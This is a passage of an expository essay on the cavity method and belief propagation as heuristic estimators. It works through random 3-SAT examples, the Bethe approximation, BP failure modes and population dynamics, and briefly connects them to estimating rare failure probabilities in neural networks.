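# The cavity method and belief propagation as heuristic estimators on random instances, and what they suggest for neural networks

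## Random instances and estimates that assume independence

The cavity method is a technique from statistical physics for estimating the properties of large systems whose parts interact at random. Physicists developed it for disordered magnets and later applied it to problems in computer science, such as counting the solutions of a random logic formula. The calculation removes one variable, treats the variables it interacted with as independent of one another, and works out the effect of putting it back. Belief propagation is an algorithm that does the same on a single system by passing probabilities back and forth between the variables and the constraints they appear in. Both methods give exact answers on some systems. On most, they give estimates without proof, some of which were later proved and others of which turned out to be wrong. That record interests people who want to estimate the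 behaviour of other large systems, such as neural networks, that are too complicated for proof and too large to test exhaustively.

### Random formulas and spin glasses

The standard test case is random k-satisfiability, or random k-SAT. An instance has n variables and m clauses, and each clause lists k literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. A solution sets each variable to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true literal. In a random instance, the m clauses are drawn independently and uniformly from all possible clauses.

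An instance with n = 4 and k = 3 has the two clauses "x1 or x2 or not x3" and "not x1 or x3 or x4". Of the sixteen assignments, the first clause rules out the two in which x1 and x2 are false and x3 is true, and the second rules out the two in which x1 is true and x3 and x4 are false, leaving twelve solutions.

The clause density α = m/n is the number of clauses per variable. It is 0.5 in the small example and 4.2 for a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,200 clauses. More clauses per variable leave fewer solutions. Achlioptas and Peres recount in *The Threshold for Random k-SAT is 2^k log 2* that experiments around 1990 suggested an abrupt change from solvable to unsolvable in large formulas. The density at which this change happens is the satisfiability threshold. A large random formula almost surely has a solution below the threshold and almost surely has none above it, where "almost surely"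 means with probability tending to 1 as n grows. Chvátal and Reed proved that the threshold is exactly 1 for k = 2. For larger k, Friedgut proved that the change is sharp, but his theorem leaves open whether its position drifts as n grows.

Physicists met the same kind of problem in studying magnets. *Theoretical analysis of optimization problems* (Altarelli, 2007) describes spin glasses as metallic compounds with a few magnetic atoms scattered at random through a non-magnetic host. At low temperature each atom's magnetization freezes in a direction that varies from place to place. In the model, many two-valued variables (spins) are coupled by random interactions that no configuration can satisfy all at once. This conflict already arises with three spins if the couplings favour equal values for spins 1 and 2 and for spins 2 and 3, but opposite values for spins 1 and 3. Of the eight configurations,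 six violate one coupling and two violate all three.

The energy H of a configuration is the number of couplings it violates. At inverse temperature β, the configuration has probability e^(−βH)/Z, where the partition function Z is the sum of e^(−βH) over all configurations. For the three spins, Z is 6e^(−β) + 2e^(−3β). Altarelli stresses that all the equilibrium properties of the system follow from Z. The average energy, for instance, is minus the derivative of ln Z with respect to β.

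A k-SAT formula fits the same scheme, with variables as spins and the number of violated clauses as energy. The four-variable formula has Z = 12 + 4e^(−β), since twelve assignments violate nothing and four violate one clause. As β goes to infinity, the second term vanishes and Z approaches 12, the number of solutions. The entropy density is the logarithm of the number of solutions, divided by n, which here is (ln 12)/4, or about 0.62. With no clauses it would be ln 2, about 0.69.

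### The average number of solutions

The crudest estimate of Z treats the clauses as independent filters. A clause of three literals fails for exactly one of the eight settings of its variables, so it keeps 7/8 of the assignments, and m = αn clauses should leave

2^n · (7/8)^(αn)

solutions. For the small formula this gives 16 × 49/64 = 12.25, against a true count of 12. Negating x1 and x3 in the second clause, so that it reads "x1 or not x3 or x4", raises the count to 13, because one assignment now violates both clauses and the two together rule out only three. The two shared variables can carry four patterns of signs in the second clause. Three of them give 12 solutions and one gives 13, and the mean is exactly 12.25. This is no accident. Since the clauses come from independent draws, the product formula is exact for the average over all formulas, and it becomes an approximation only when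 someone applies it to a particular formula or to a typical one.

The average number of solutions grows exponentially with n when ln 2 − α ln(8/7) is positive and shrinks exponentially when it is negative. The expression is zero at α = ln 2 / ln(8/7), about 5.19, so above that density the average tends to zero. Because the number of solutions is a whole number, the probability that there is at least one cannot exceed the average (a case of Markov's inequality), so it also tends to zero. The 3-SAT threshold is therefore at most 5.19. Achlioptas and Peres credit the argument to Franco and Paull in the early 1980s. The bound is usually stated in the simpler form 2^k ln 2, which gives 5.55 at k = 3.

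A large expected number of solutions does not imply that a formula is likely to have one, and the bound can be far off. For 2-SAT the same calculation gives 2.41, while the true threshold is 1. For 3-SAT the refined cavity method puts the threshold at about 4.267, where the expected number of solutions for a formula with 1,000 variables is still more than 10^53. The estimate is more accurate for long clauses. At k = 20 it gives about 726,817, and Achlioptas and Peres proved that the threshold is at least 726,809.

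An average can be far from the typical value when rare cases dominate it. If 999 out of 1,000 formulas have no solutions and the other has a million, the average number of solutions is 1,000, but the typical number is zero. A short calculation shows that rare formulas also dominate the average in random 3-SAT at every density.

Each formula contributes to the average number of solutions in proportion to how many solutions it has. Drawing formulas with these weights is equivalent to picking an assignment at random and then drawing only clauses that it satisfies. A clause has eight possible patterns of true and false literals, seven of them allowed, and a given literal is true in four of those seven. So each literal agrees with the chosen assignment with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2, and each variable tends to appear more often with the sign that agrees. At α = 4.2, the squared difference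 between a variable's plain and negated occurrences, averaged over the variables, is about 12.6 in an ordinary formula and about 15.8 in a formula drawn with these weights. This average barely fluctuates when n is large, so the formulas that account for most of the average number of solutions are exponentially rare in n among ordinary draws, and a typical formula has exponentially fewer solutions than the average.

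Achlioptas and Peres trace the same problem to what they call "populism", the tendency of solutions to give each variable the value that satisfies most of its occurrences. Solutions that do this resemble each other, so a formula that has one is more likely to have others nearby. They show that at every density the mean of the squared number of solutions exceeds the square of the mean number by a factor exponential in n.

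The logarithm of Z behaves much better because it is roughly a sum of many local contributions. When two formulas share no variables, their joint count is the product of their counts, so the logarithms add. With a finite penalty β per violated clause, replacing one clause changes ln Z by at most β, which is enough to prove that ln Z divided by n varies little from one large formula to another. A finite β also avoids taking the logarithm of zero when a formula has no solutions. The cavity method is designed to compute the typical value of ln Z per variable. This value can never exceed the logarithm of the average of Z, divided by n, and the gap between the two is the error in the crude estimate.

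### Taking a variable out

Treating all the clauses as independent ignores the variables they share. The cavity method accounts for this sharing, which is possible because a random formula is sparse. At α = 4.2 a variable appears in about 12.6 clauses, so it shares a clause with about 25 other variables, its neighbours. In a formula with a million variables, the chance that some pair of those neighbours shares another clause is below one per cent. Other paths between them are long, with a typical length that grows with ln n. The graph of variables and clauses is therefore locally a tree, and a variable's neighbours are linked mainly through the variable itself.

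The formula with clauses "x1 or x2 or x3" and "x1 or x4 or x5" shows how this improves the estimate. The independent-filter estimate is 32 × 49/64 = 24.5 solutions. Removing x1 and its two clauses leaves the other four variables free and independent. If we then restore x1 as true, both clauses hold for all 16 settings of the others. If we restore it as false, each clause needs at least one of its two remaining variables to be true, which happens in three of their four settings, so 3 × 3 = 9 settings satisfy both clauses. The total, 25, is exact, and x1 is true in 16 of the 25 solutions.

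This calculation assumed independence too, but only after setting aside x1, the source of the correlation between the two clauses. In a real formula, x2 and the other variables appear in further clauses, so their probabilities must be calculated the same way, and so on outwards. The calculation also assumes that influence travelling along the long loops dies out. A tree-like graph does not guarantee this. At high enough density, distant variables can stay correlated even though every loop is long, and the estimate then fails for a reason that can't be found by examining any small neighbourhood.

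### Heuristic estimators

Reasoning of this kind appears in many fields, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to give a general account of it in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Their central notion, the presumption of independence, is that someone who is estimating the mean of a product XY and knows nothing about how X and Y are related should by default use the product of the means, E[X]·E[Y], and revise the estimate if they learn of a relation.

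Christiano and colleagues' leading example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Assuming that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. The events are related, most plainly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is, and the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The same assumption gives the same initial estimate for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, since a short interval may hold no twin primes even when the estimate is one. They call the other defeasibility, the possibility that an unnoticed relation overturns the estimate, and the probabilities that the argument yields do not include it.

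An estimated probability of 100% can be wrong. If we assume independence, we expect a³ + b³ = c³ to have infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, very thinly spread, and the probability that at least one exists comes out as 1, but there are none. An algebraic identity generates further solutions from any given one, and careful work shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one. The argument therefore multiplied probabilities as if they were independent when they were not, although no single step looks wrong.

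In their definition, a heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. A proof verifier accepts, rejects or stays agnostic, whereas an estimator always returns a number, even when it has no arguments. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* illustrates this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no calculation, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that computes the first digit, a 5, moves the guess to 90.5, and an argument that computes the second, a 4, moves it back to 90. Similarly, 24.5 is a sensible default for the five-variable formula above, and the observation that both clauses contain x1 is an argument that moves the guess to 25.

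Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Proofs count: for any proof that X ≥ 0 there is an argument that keeps the estimate at or above zero, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing either.
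- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

They knew of no estimator that satisfies the whole list, though it looks modest. Their own best attempt, cumulant propagation, tracks selected correlations through a calculation and sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. The difficulty is generalizing the last property to cases where only some correlations are known, without letting in spurious arguments.

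They deliberately did not require each new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, though a reader might expect that property. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who selects arguments to mislead will usually succeed, so an estimate deserves trust only to the extent that the arguments were chosen fairly.

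Christiano and colleagues refer to the cavity method only through a citation. They list a 2002 paper on random k-satisfiability by the physicists Marc Mézard and Riccardo Zecchina among existing examples of probabilistic heuristic arguments, but don't analyze it. The method fits their idea of a heuristic argument more closely than a passing reference suggests. Christiano and colleagues also quote the mathematician Terence Tao's rule that when two events have an obvious correlation and nobody suspects any other, they should be treated as independent given whatever causes it. Taking x1 out of the five-variable formula applies this rule.

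### Deduction, sampling and rare events

The obvious alternative is sampling (Monte Carlo estimation), which means running many random cases and averaging the results. Christiano and colleagues grant that if a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, this is better evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than any heuristic argument, because no overlooked consideration could overturn it. But they want a different kind of estimate, which they call deductive, that works forward from the circuit's definition to its behaviour. Sampling is inductive, because we observe outputs and infer that some unknown feature of the circuit explains them.

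The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between deductive estimation and sampling. Suppose the only available argument suggests that a network with n-bit inputs has mean output 0, but the network returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A deductive estimator should then estimate the mean as 100/2^n, because it counts the hundred known outputs and infers nothing about the rest. Sampling gives 1. If the network always returns 1, sampling is right, and a deductive estimator needs an explanation of why to reach the same estimate. Nobody has formally defined this distinction. Banning randomness isn't enough, because a fixed list of random-looking inputs works as well as a random one and explains as little.

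Sampling is impractical for estimating the probability of rare events. For a random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses, the average fraction of assignments that are solutions is (7/8)^300, about 4 × 10^−18. A sampler would need to test more than 10^17 random assignments to expect one solution, while the deductive estimate takes one line of arithmetic.

Neural networks raise the same problem when the failure of interest almost never occurs. Developers judge a network mainly by running it on examples, and a test set of a million inputs is unlikely to contain a failure that occurs once in a billion. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center imagine a second program that flags a model's catastrophic outputs, and they want to estimate the probability of a flag. Suppose the program flags an output exactly when three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, and the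 model's structure implies that the conditions are independent. The probability of a flag is then 10^−18, and estimating it takes about 3 million samples if each condition is measured separately, compared with about 10^18 if the flag is sampled directly.

The estimate in that example depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single unusual kind of input triggers all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The lopsided formulas that distort the average count in 3-SAT and the identity that links solutions for cubes cause the same type of error. In both cases, somebody had to find the relation before the estimate could improve.

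Researchers at the Alignment Research Center conjecture that a deductive estimator can always do at least as well as sampling for the same computing time, and they test the conjecture on random problems before trained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls randomly initialized networks the "base case" for any study of trained ones. One of its test problems is counting the solutions of a random 3-SAT formula. The researchers report that their methods roughly match or beat sampling on this problem, up to logarithmic factors, but the details are still in working notes rather than a finished paper.

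## Running belief propagation on one instance

The five-variable formula needed only one removal, but belief propagation (BP) does the cavity calculation for every variable of a formula at once and repeats it until the results stop changing. Given a particular formula, BP estimates the fraction of solutions in which each variable is true and the total number of solutions.

### The messages

The factor graph of a formula has one node for each variable, one node for each clause, and an edge between a variable and every clause in which it appears. A 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 4,200 clauses has 12,600 edges. BP stores two numbers on each edge, one for each direction, and these numbers are the messages. *Local entropy as a measure for sampling solutions in Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, a 2015 paper, gives them a convenient form for k-SAT:

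- u(i→a), from variable i to clause a, is the probability that i's literal in a is false, in the formula with clause a deleted.
- w(a→i), from clause a to variable i, is the probability that all the other literals in a are false, again with a deleted.

Each kind of message follows from the other. A clause multiplies what arrives from its other variables:

w(a→i) = the product of u(j→a) over the variables j in a other than i.

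For a variable the rule is

u(i→a) = S / (S + O),

where S is the product of 1 − w(b→i) over the other clauses b in which i has the same sign as in a, and O is the same product over the clauses in which i has the opposite sign. A product with no terms equals 1. To see where the rule comes from, give i the value that makes its literal in a false. The same value makes i's literal false in every same-sign clause, and each of those clauses then holds only if one of its other literals is true, which has probability 1 − w. The other value of i puts the opposite-sign clauses in that position. S and O are therefore the relative weights of the two values.

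The procedure is short:

1. Set every u to 1/2.
2. Compute every w from the current u's.
3. Compute every u from the new w's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no message changes by more than a small tolerance. The messages are then at a fixed point.
5. For each variable, let T be the product of 1 − w over the clauses that contain it negated, and F the product over the clauses that contain it plain. The estimated probability that the variable is true is T/(T + F).

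The fixed point also gives an estimate of the number of solutions, the Bethe estimate. For each variable, V = T + F is the factor by which the count grows when the variable and all its clauses go back into the formula. (For x1 in the five-variable formula, V is 1 + 9/16, and 16 × 25/16 = 25.) Multiplying all the V's counts each clause k times, once for each of its variables, so the estimate divides out the surplus:

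Z ≈ (product of all V) / (product of all C^(k−1)),

where C, for each clause, is 1 minus the product of its k incoming u's, or the probability that the clause would hold if it were added last.

Independence enters at a single line of the derivation. Del Ferraro, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Cavity Method*, lecture notes from a course by Marc Mézard, add a new variable to a large random system and write the joint probability of all its future neighbours as a product:

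P(x_1, x_2, x_3, …) ≈ P(x_1) · P(x_2) · P(x_3) · …

They justify the independence assumption by noting that paths between variables in a sparse random graph are long. The rest of the derivation uses only ordinary probability. In the updates above, the assumption allows us to multiply over the literals inside a clause and over the clauses around a variable.

### A formula without loops

The formula "x1 or x2" and "not x2 or x3" has three variables and two clauses, a and b. Each clause rules out one in four settings of its two variables, so treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of 8 × (3/4)² = 4.5 solutions. The true number is 4, because there are two solutions with x2 true, where x3 must be true and x1 is free, and two with x2 false, where x1 must be true and x3 is free.

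The variables x1 and x3 each appear in only one clause, so nothing constrains them when that clause is deleted, and their BP messages stay at 1/2. When clause a is deleted, x2 appears only in b, as "not x2". If x2 is true, b is satisfied only when x3 satisfies it, which has probability 1/2. If x2 is false, b is always satisfied. The weights for true and false are therefore 1/2 and 1, so x2 is false with probability 2/3, and u(x2→a) = 2/3. By the same reasoning, x2 is true with probability 2/3 when b is deleted.

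These messages are already at the fixed point. For x1, T is 1 and F is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, so x1 is true with probability 3/4, which is correct, since x1 is true in three of the four solutions. The V's are 4/3, 1 and 4/3, and each clause has C = 1 − (1/2)(2/3) = 2/3. The Bethe estimate is (16/9)/(4/9) = 4.

Deleting the receiving clause matters because the effect of clause a on x2 would otherwise be counted as new evidence about x1. In the full formula, x2 is false in half the solutions, not two thirds. If x2 passed that probability to clause a, the calculation for x1 would give 2/3 instead of 3/4.

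Belief propagation is exact on any tree. Deleting a clause a from a tree leaves k separate pieces, one for each variable in a. The pieces share no variables, so the independence that belief propagation assumes does hold. A variable at the end of a branch has no other clause, so its message of 1/2 is exact. Each update combines exact probabilities for separate pieces into the exact probability for a larger piece. Messages therefore become exact from the ends of the branches inwards, and all of them are exact after at most as many rounds as the length of the longest path.

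For the count, let N(j→a) be the number of ways to satisfy the piece that contains j after clause a is deleted. C for clause a is Z divided by the product of N(j→a) over the k variables j in a. V for variable i is Z divided by the product of N(j→a) over every clause a containing i and every other variable j in that clause. In the Bethe estimate, each N(j→a) appears k − 1 times in the numerator and k − 1 times in the denominator, so these terms cancel and leave Z raised to the power n − m(k − 1). The factor graph has n + m nodes and km edges, and a tree has one fewer edge than nodes, so the power is 1.

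### Closing a loop

Adding a third clause c, "not x3 or x1", closes a loop from x1 through x2 and x3 and back to x1. The independent-filter estimate falls to 8 × (3/4)³ = 3.375, while the true count is 3. If x1 is false, clause a makes x2 true, clause b makes x3 true, and clause c makes x1 true, which is a contradiction. So x1 is true in every solution. Only clause b then constrains x2 and x3, and three of their four settings satisfy it.

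The BP updates are the same as before. The message u(x1→a) starts at 1/2, takes the values 0.333, 0.250, 0.200, 0.222, 0.231, 0.235 and 0.233 in the first seven rounds, and settles at (5 − √13)/6, about 0.232. At the fixed point, the messages from x2 to a and from x3 to c are both 0.697. BP gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.303²), or about 0.92, that x1 is true, while the correct value is 1. For x2 it gives 0.36, while the correct value is 1/3. The V's for x1, x2 and x3 are 1.092, 1.202 and 1.202, the C's for a, b and c are 0.838, 0.680 and 0.838, and the Bethe estimate is 3.303. This is slightly closer to the true count of 3 than the 3.375 from multiplying clause probabilities.

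A small matrix explains the number. Cut the loop at x1, so that the chain starts at x1 and ends at a separate copy of it, and count the settings of x2 and x3 that satisfy the three clauses for each pair of end values. With rows for the starting value (false, then true) and columns for the final value, the counts are

[[0, 1], [1, 3]].

Only the diagonal entries, where both ends agree, count solutions of the original formula, so the exact count is the trace, 0 + 3 = 3. The trace is also the sum of the matrix's two eigenvalues, (3 + √13)/2 ≈ 3.303 and (3 − √13)/2 ≈ −0.303. BP returns only the larger one.

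Each update uses only messages from immediate neighbours, so BP sends the same messages on a loop as on a longer loop made of several copies of it. A loop of two copies (six variables, six clauses) has 11 solutions, or √11 ≈ 3.317 for each copy. With three copies there are 36 solutions, or 3.302 for each copy, and the figure tends to 3.303 as the number of copies grows. BP in effect computes the growth rate of an endless chain, in which no path from x1 leads back to it. The example also shows why long loops often do little harm. BP's estimate is about 10% too high for the three-variable loop, 0.8% too low for the six-variable loop and 0.08% too high for the nine-variable loop.

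The error shrinks because the influence of x1 on distant variables fades along the chain. If the influence does not fade, a longer ring does not reduce the error. For example, if the constraints on a ring require each variable to equal the next one, there are two solutions at any length, all true and all false, but BP started from uniform messages estimates that there is only one. A later section covers corrections for loops.

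### When the messages do not settle

In the loop of three clauses, the messages converge from any starting values between 0 and 1. Each trip round the loop shrinks the distance to the fixed point by a factor of about 11, the ratio of the two eigenvalues (3.303 to 0.303). Here this ratio governs both the speed of convergence and the accuracy of the result, but in general neither fast convergence nor accuracy is guaranteed. Mooij (2008) notes in *Understanding and Improving Belief Propagation* that computing exact probabilities in such systems is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and that approximating them within given error bounds is also NP-hard.

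BP can go wrong when it has several fixed points. *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms* (Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss, 2004) gives an example with four two-valued variables and a factor between every pair. (Factors generalize clauses by allowing any non-negative weight for a setting, not only 0 or 1.) Each factor has weight e^(1/T) if its two values are equal and e^(−1/T) if they differ, where T acts as a temperature. Above T = 2/ln 3, about 1.82, there is only one fixed point with all messages identical, and it makes every variable true with probability 1/2. Below that temperature this fixed point becomes unstable, so any small lean in the messages grows, and two stable ones appear, one leaning towards true and one towards false.

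The numbers are easy to work out at T = 1, and the exact Z is the sum of the weights of the 16 settings. The table also includes a variant with the two weights swapped, so that pairs with different values get the larger weight.

| Pairs prefer to be | Fixed point | Probability of true | Estimate of Z | Exact Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | no lean | 0.5 | 216 | 815.7 |
| equal | leaning true | 0.996 | 408.6 | 815.7 |
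| equal | leaning false | 0.004 | 408.6 | 815.7 |
| different | no lean | 0.5 | 216 | 52.3 |

When pairs prefer to be equal, most of the weight is on the two settings in which all four variables agree. Each leaning fixed point describes one of these settings and gives an estimate close to half of Z. The two estimates sum to 817, within 0.2% of the exact value. The probabilities at either leaning fixed point are nearly right for the half it describes. They are badly wrong for the whole system, where every variable is true exactly half the time by symmetry. The fixed point with no lean gets the probabilities right but underestimates Z by a factor of almost four.

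The starting messages determine which of these answers BP returns. Uniform messages are the usual choice, but in this example they are a fixed point, so a run that starts there never moves and returns the worst of the three estimates. This is a reason to run BP from several random starts. If the runs give different answers, no single one describes the whole system.

The swapped weights produce the other common failure, oscillation. Suppose every message starts with a slight lean towards true and all the messages update at once. Since each variable should differ from its neighbours, the next messages all lean towards false, and the ones after that lean towards true again. The swings grow until each variable's estimated probability of being true alternates between 99.6% and 0.4%.

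The standard remedy is damping, which replaces each message with a mixture of its old value and its newly computed one:

new message = ε · old message + (1 − ε) · computed message,

with ε between 0 and 1. The same mixture can be applied to the logarithms of the messages. With ε = 1/2 in logarithms, the lean in this example at least halves in every round and the messages settle at the fixed point with no lean. Damping leaves the fixed points where they were, however, and the estimate there is 216 against a true 52.3. Four two-valued variables cannot all differ from one another, and the loops through which this conflict acts are only three variables long.

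Changing the order of the updates is another option. Mooij lists several schedules besides updating everything at once, including a random order and always updating the message that would change most. Kuck, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Belief Propagation Neural Networks*, replaced the fixed fraction ε with a trained function that takes all the message changes as input together. The trained version converged 1.7 times faster than ordinary BP on spin models with pairwise couplings. In experiments on counting the solutions of logic formulas, they found it very difficult to get ordinary BP to converge at all. For random k-SAT, such difficulty is closely tied to how the solutions split into clusters at high clause density, which a later section covers.

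### What a fixed point optimizes

The BP updates work on trees, but it is not obvious why their fixed points should be meaningful on a graph with loops. Yedidia and colleagues explained this by connecting BP to an older approximation in physics.

Start from an exact statement. Take any trial probability distribution over the solutions of a formula. Its entropy is at most ln Z, and reaches ln Z only when the distribution gives every solution the same probability. Maximizing entropy over all such distributions would therefore count the solutions exactly, but a distribution over 1,000 variables has far too many entries to write down. (With soft factors the same statement holds for entropy minus average energy. Physicists flip the sign and minimize the result, which they call the free energy.)

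The Bethe approximation keeps only the small pieces of the distribution. These are a probability table for each variable and a table for each clause over the settings of its own variables, and the tables must agree wherever they overlap. It replaces the true entropy with

(sum of the clause entropies) − (sum over variables of (d − 1) × the variable's entropy),

where d is the number of clauses in which the variable appears. The subtraction corrects for counting a variable once in each of its clauses. In the two-clause formula above, each clause has three allowed settings with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, an entropy of 1.5 bits. Only x2 appears in two clauses, and its entropy is 1 bit. The total is 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2 bits, which is 2² = 4 solutions. On a tree this expression always equals the true entropy, because the full distribution is the product of the clause tables divided by the variable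 tables, each raised to the power d − 1.

Yedidia and colleagues proved that, as long as no table contains a zero, the fixed points of BP are exactly the stationary points of the Bethe free energy, where no small allowed change in the tables alters the free energy to first order. The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for optimizing under constraints. Each requirement that a clause table agree with a variable table adds a multiplier, and setting the derivatives to zero gives the BP equations, with the multipliers as logarithms of the messages.

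The proven version of the theorem requires strictly positive factors, which excludes SAT formulas because a clause gives weight zero to the setting that violates it. Yedidia and colleagues believe the correspondence extends to such hard constraints, but they say their argument is not completely rigorous. For strictly positive factors, they also prove that at least one fixed point exists, though not that BP reaches it. A formula's factors are strictly positive if each violated clause has a finite penalty β, as used earlier.

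This correspondence lets us consider the estimate separately from the algorithm that finds it. According to *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022), a message update sets one derivative of the free energy to zero while holding everything else fixed. This often lowers the free energy but is not a step of gradient descent, so the messages can oscillate, as seen above. Mooij describes slower methods, called double-loop algorithms, that minimize the Bethe free energy directly and always converge. Their estimates still contain any error in the Bethe approximation.

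The size of the error depends on the loops. *Loop Calculus for Non-Binary Alphabets using Concepts from Information Geometry* (2013) explains that without loops, the Bethe free energy is convex and its single minimum is exactly −ln Z. With loops, it can have several minima, and a BP fixed point need not be the lowest.

On a graph with loops, the Bethe estimate can also exceed the true count. Restricting the search to a simple family of genuine distributions never overestimates the count, because the entropy of a distribution over solutions is at most ln Z. The Bethe estimate has no such bound, because its tables can be consistent with each other without matching any overall distribution. In the three-clause loop, the BP tables never violate a clause, yet they make x1 false with probability 0.08, even though x1 is true in every solution. This allows the estimate of 3.303 to exceed the true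 count. Yedidia and colleagues give a similar example with three variables whose pairwise preferences conflict.

### Origins and a working use

Several fields arrived at this method separately. Crotti (2025), in *The cavity method for in and out of equilibrium systems*, traces it to the 1930s, when the physicists Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls studied magnets by assuming that two neighbouring spins influence each other only through their direct interaction. The name "cavity" came later and refers to the hole left by a removed spin. In 1963 Robert Gallager proposed the message-passing algorithm for decoding error-correcting codes. Judea Pearl introduced it into artificial intelligence in the 1980s, under the name belief propagation, for reasoning with networks of uncertain facts. The link between the algorithm and Bethe's approximation became clear only around 2001, through the work of Yedidia,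 Freeman and Weiss.

Gallager's application, decoding low-density parity-check codes, is still in use. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. In a low-density parity-check code, the bits of a valid message must satisfy many checks, each requiring a small group of bits to contain an even number of ones. The factor graph has bits in place of variables and checks in place of clauses. Like the factor graph of a random k-SAT formula, it is sparse, so most of its loops are long.

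Suppose the channel flips each bit with probability 0.1 and the receiver sees a 1. Before any checks, the bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Suppose one check joins it to two other bits, both received as 0. If the bit is 1, exactly one of the other two must be 1, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If it is 0, the other two must be equal, which has probability 0.82. The probability that the bit is 1 therefore falls to 0.9 × 0.18 / (0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82) ≈ 0.66. A second check of the same kind, on two further bits received as 0, lowers it to 0.30, so the decoder now favours 0. The decoder does this calculation for every bit at once and uses the revised probabilities in the next round.

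Gallager's codes attracted little attention until the 1990s, when their revival led engineers to use belief propagation successfully for communication over noisy channels. Codes of this type are now part of the 5G and Wi-Fi standards. A decoder can test whether its final answer satisfies every parity constraint, but someone counting solutions has no comparable check.

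## Estimating the typical instance, and the signs that the estimate is wrong

Running belief propagation on a random 3-SAT formula with a million variables and three million clauses produces nine million messages u(i→a), one for each edge. Another random formula of the same size has different edges and messages, but a histogram of its messages looks almost the same. The cavity method estimates the typical instance by calculating this histogram without drawing any formula, then deriving the entropy density from it.

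### An equation for the distribution of messages

The message u(i→a) is the probability that variable i's literal in clause a is false when a is absent, and it depends on the other clauses that contain i. In a large random formula, the number of those clauses in which i has the same sign as in a follows a Poisson distribution with mean αk/2, or 4.5 for 3-SAT at density α = 3. The number in which i has the opposite sign is an independent Poisson variable with the same mean. Each clause contributes a w, the product of the k − 1 messages from its other variables.

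Because the paths between those variables are long, the cavity method treats their messages as independent. Because no edge of a random formula is special, every message must also have the same distribution as u(i→a) itself. The BP update then becomes an equation for that distribution:

u =ᵈ S / (S + O),

where S is a product of s factors (1 − w), O is a product of o such factors, s and o are independent Poisson numbers with mean αk/2, and each w is the product of k − 1 independent copies of u. The symbol =ᵈ means that the two sides have the same distribution. Montanari, Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian (2008), in *Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability*, write the same equation in other variables.

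Physicists call this the replica symmetric (RS) equation, after an older way of deriving it. The replica method averages Z^r over random instances for whole numbers r, which is equivalent to studying r copies, or replicas, of the system. It then extrapolates to r = 0, where (Z^r − 1)/r approaches ln Z. The simplest version treats all the replicas alike. *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) describes the cavity method, which uses no replicas, as still non-rigorous but with assumptions that are easier to see. For random formulas, the RS assumption is that two randomly chosen variables become independent as n grows.

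### Population dynamics

The unknown in the RS equation is a whole distribution, and for k-SAT nobody has a closed formula for it. The standard numerical method, population dynamics, represents the distribution by a long list of sample values:

1. Fill a list with, say, 100,000 copies of u = 1/2.
2. Draw the numbers s and o from the Poisson distribution with mean αk/2.
3. For each of the s + o clauses, pick k − 1 members of the list at random and multiply them to get w.
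4. Compute S, O and the new u = S/(S + O), and write it over a randomly chosen member of the list.
5. Repeat until the average and the spread of the list stop drifting.

For 3-SAT, every w starts at 1/4. If the draws are s = 3 and o = 5, the new message is (3/4)³ / ((3/4)³ + (3/4)⁵) = 0.64. If they are s = 5 and o = 3, it is 0.36. Once the list contains these values, the w's vary, from 0.13 when both parents are at 0.36 to 0.41 when both are at 0.64. The list then spreads out further until its distribution stops changing.

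Unlike the variables in a formula, members of the list have no fixed neighbours. Every update draws fresh parents, so an influence almost never travels round a loop and returns. The computation does not use the formula's size n, and its result is a prediction for n tending to infinity. The length of the list limits only the numerical precision.

Later papers usually credit the algorithm to Mézard and Parisi, who used it in *The Bethe lattice spin glass revisited* for spin glasses on sparse random graphs. The members of the list can be more complex than single numbers. In *Cavity method for quantum spin glasses on the Bethe lattice* (2007), each one describes the whole history of a quantum spin. *Glass models on Bethe lattices* replaces only a fraction of the list at each step because of an instability in the equations, a precaution that resembles damping in BP.

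### The entropy of a typical formula

The Bethe estimate has one factor V for each variable and divides by C^(k−1) for each clause. A formula has α clauses per variable, so taking the logarithm, dividing by n and averaging over random formulas gives the RS formula:

entropy density = E[ln V] − α(k − 1) · E[ln C],

where E is the average over messages drawn from the list.

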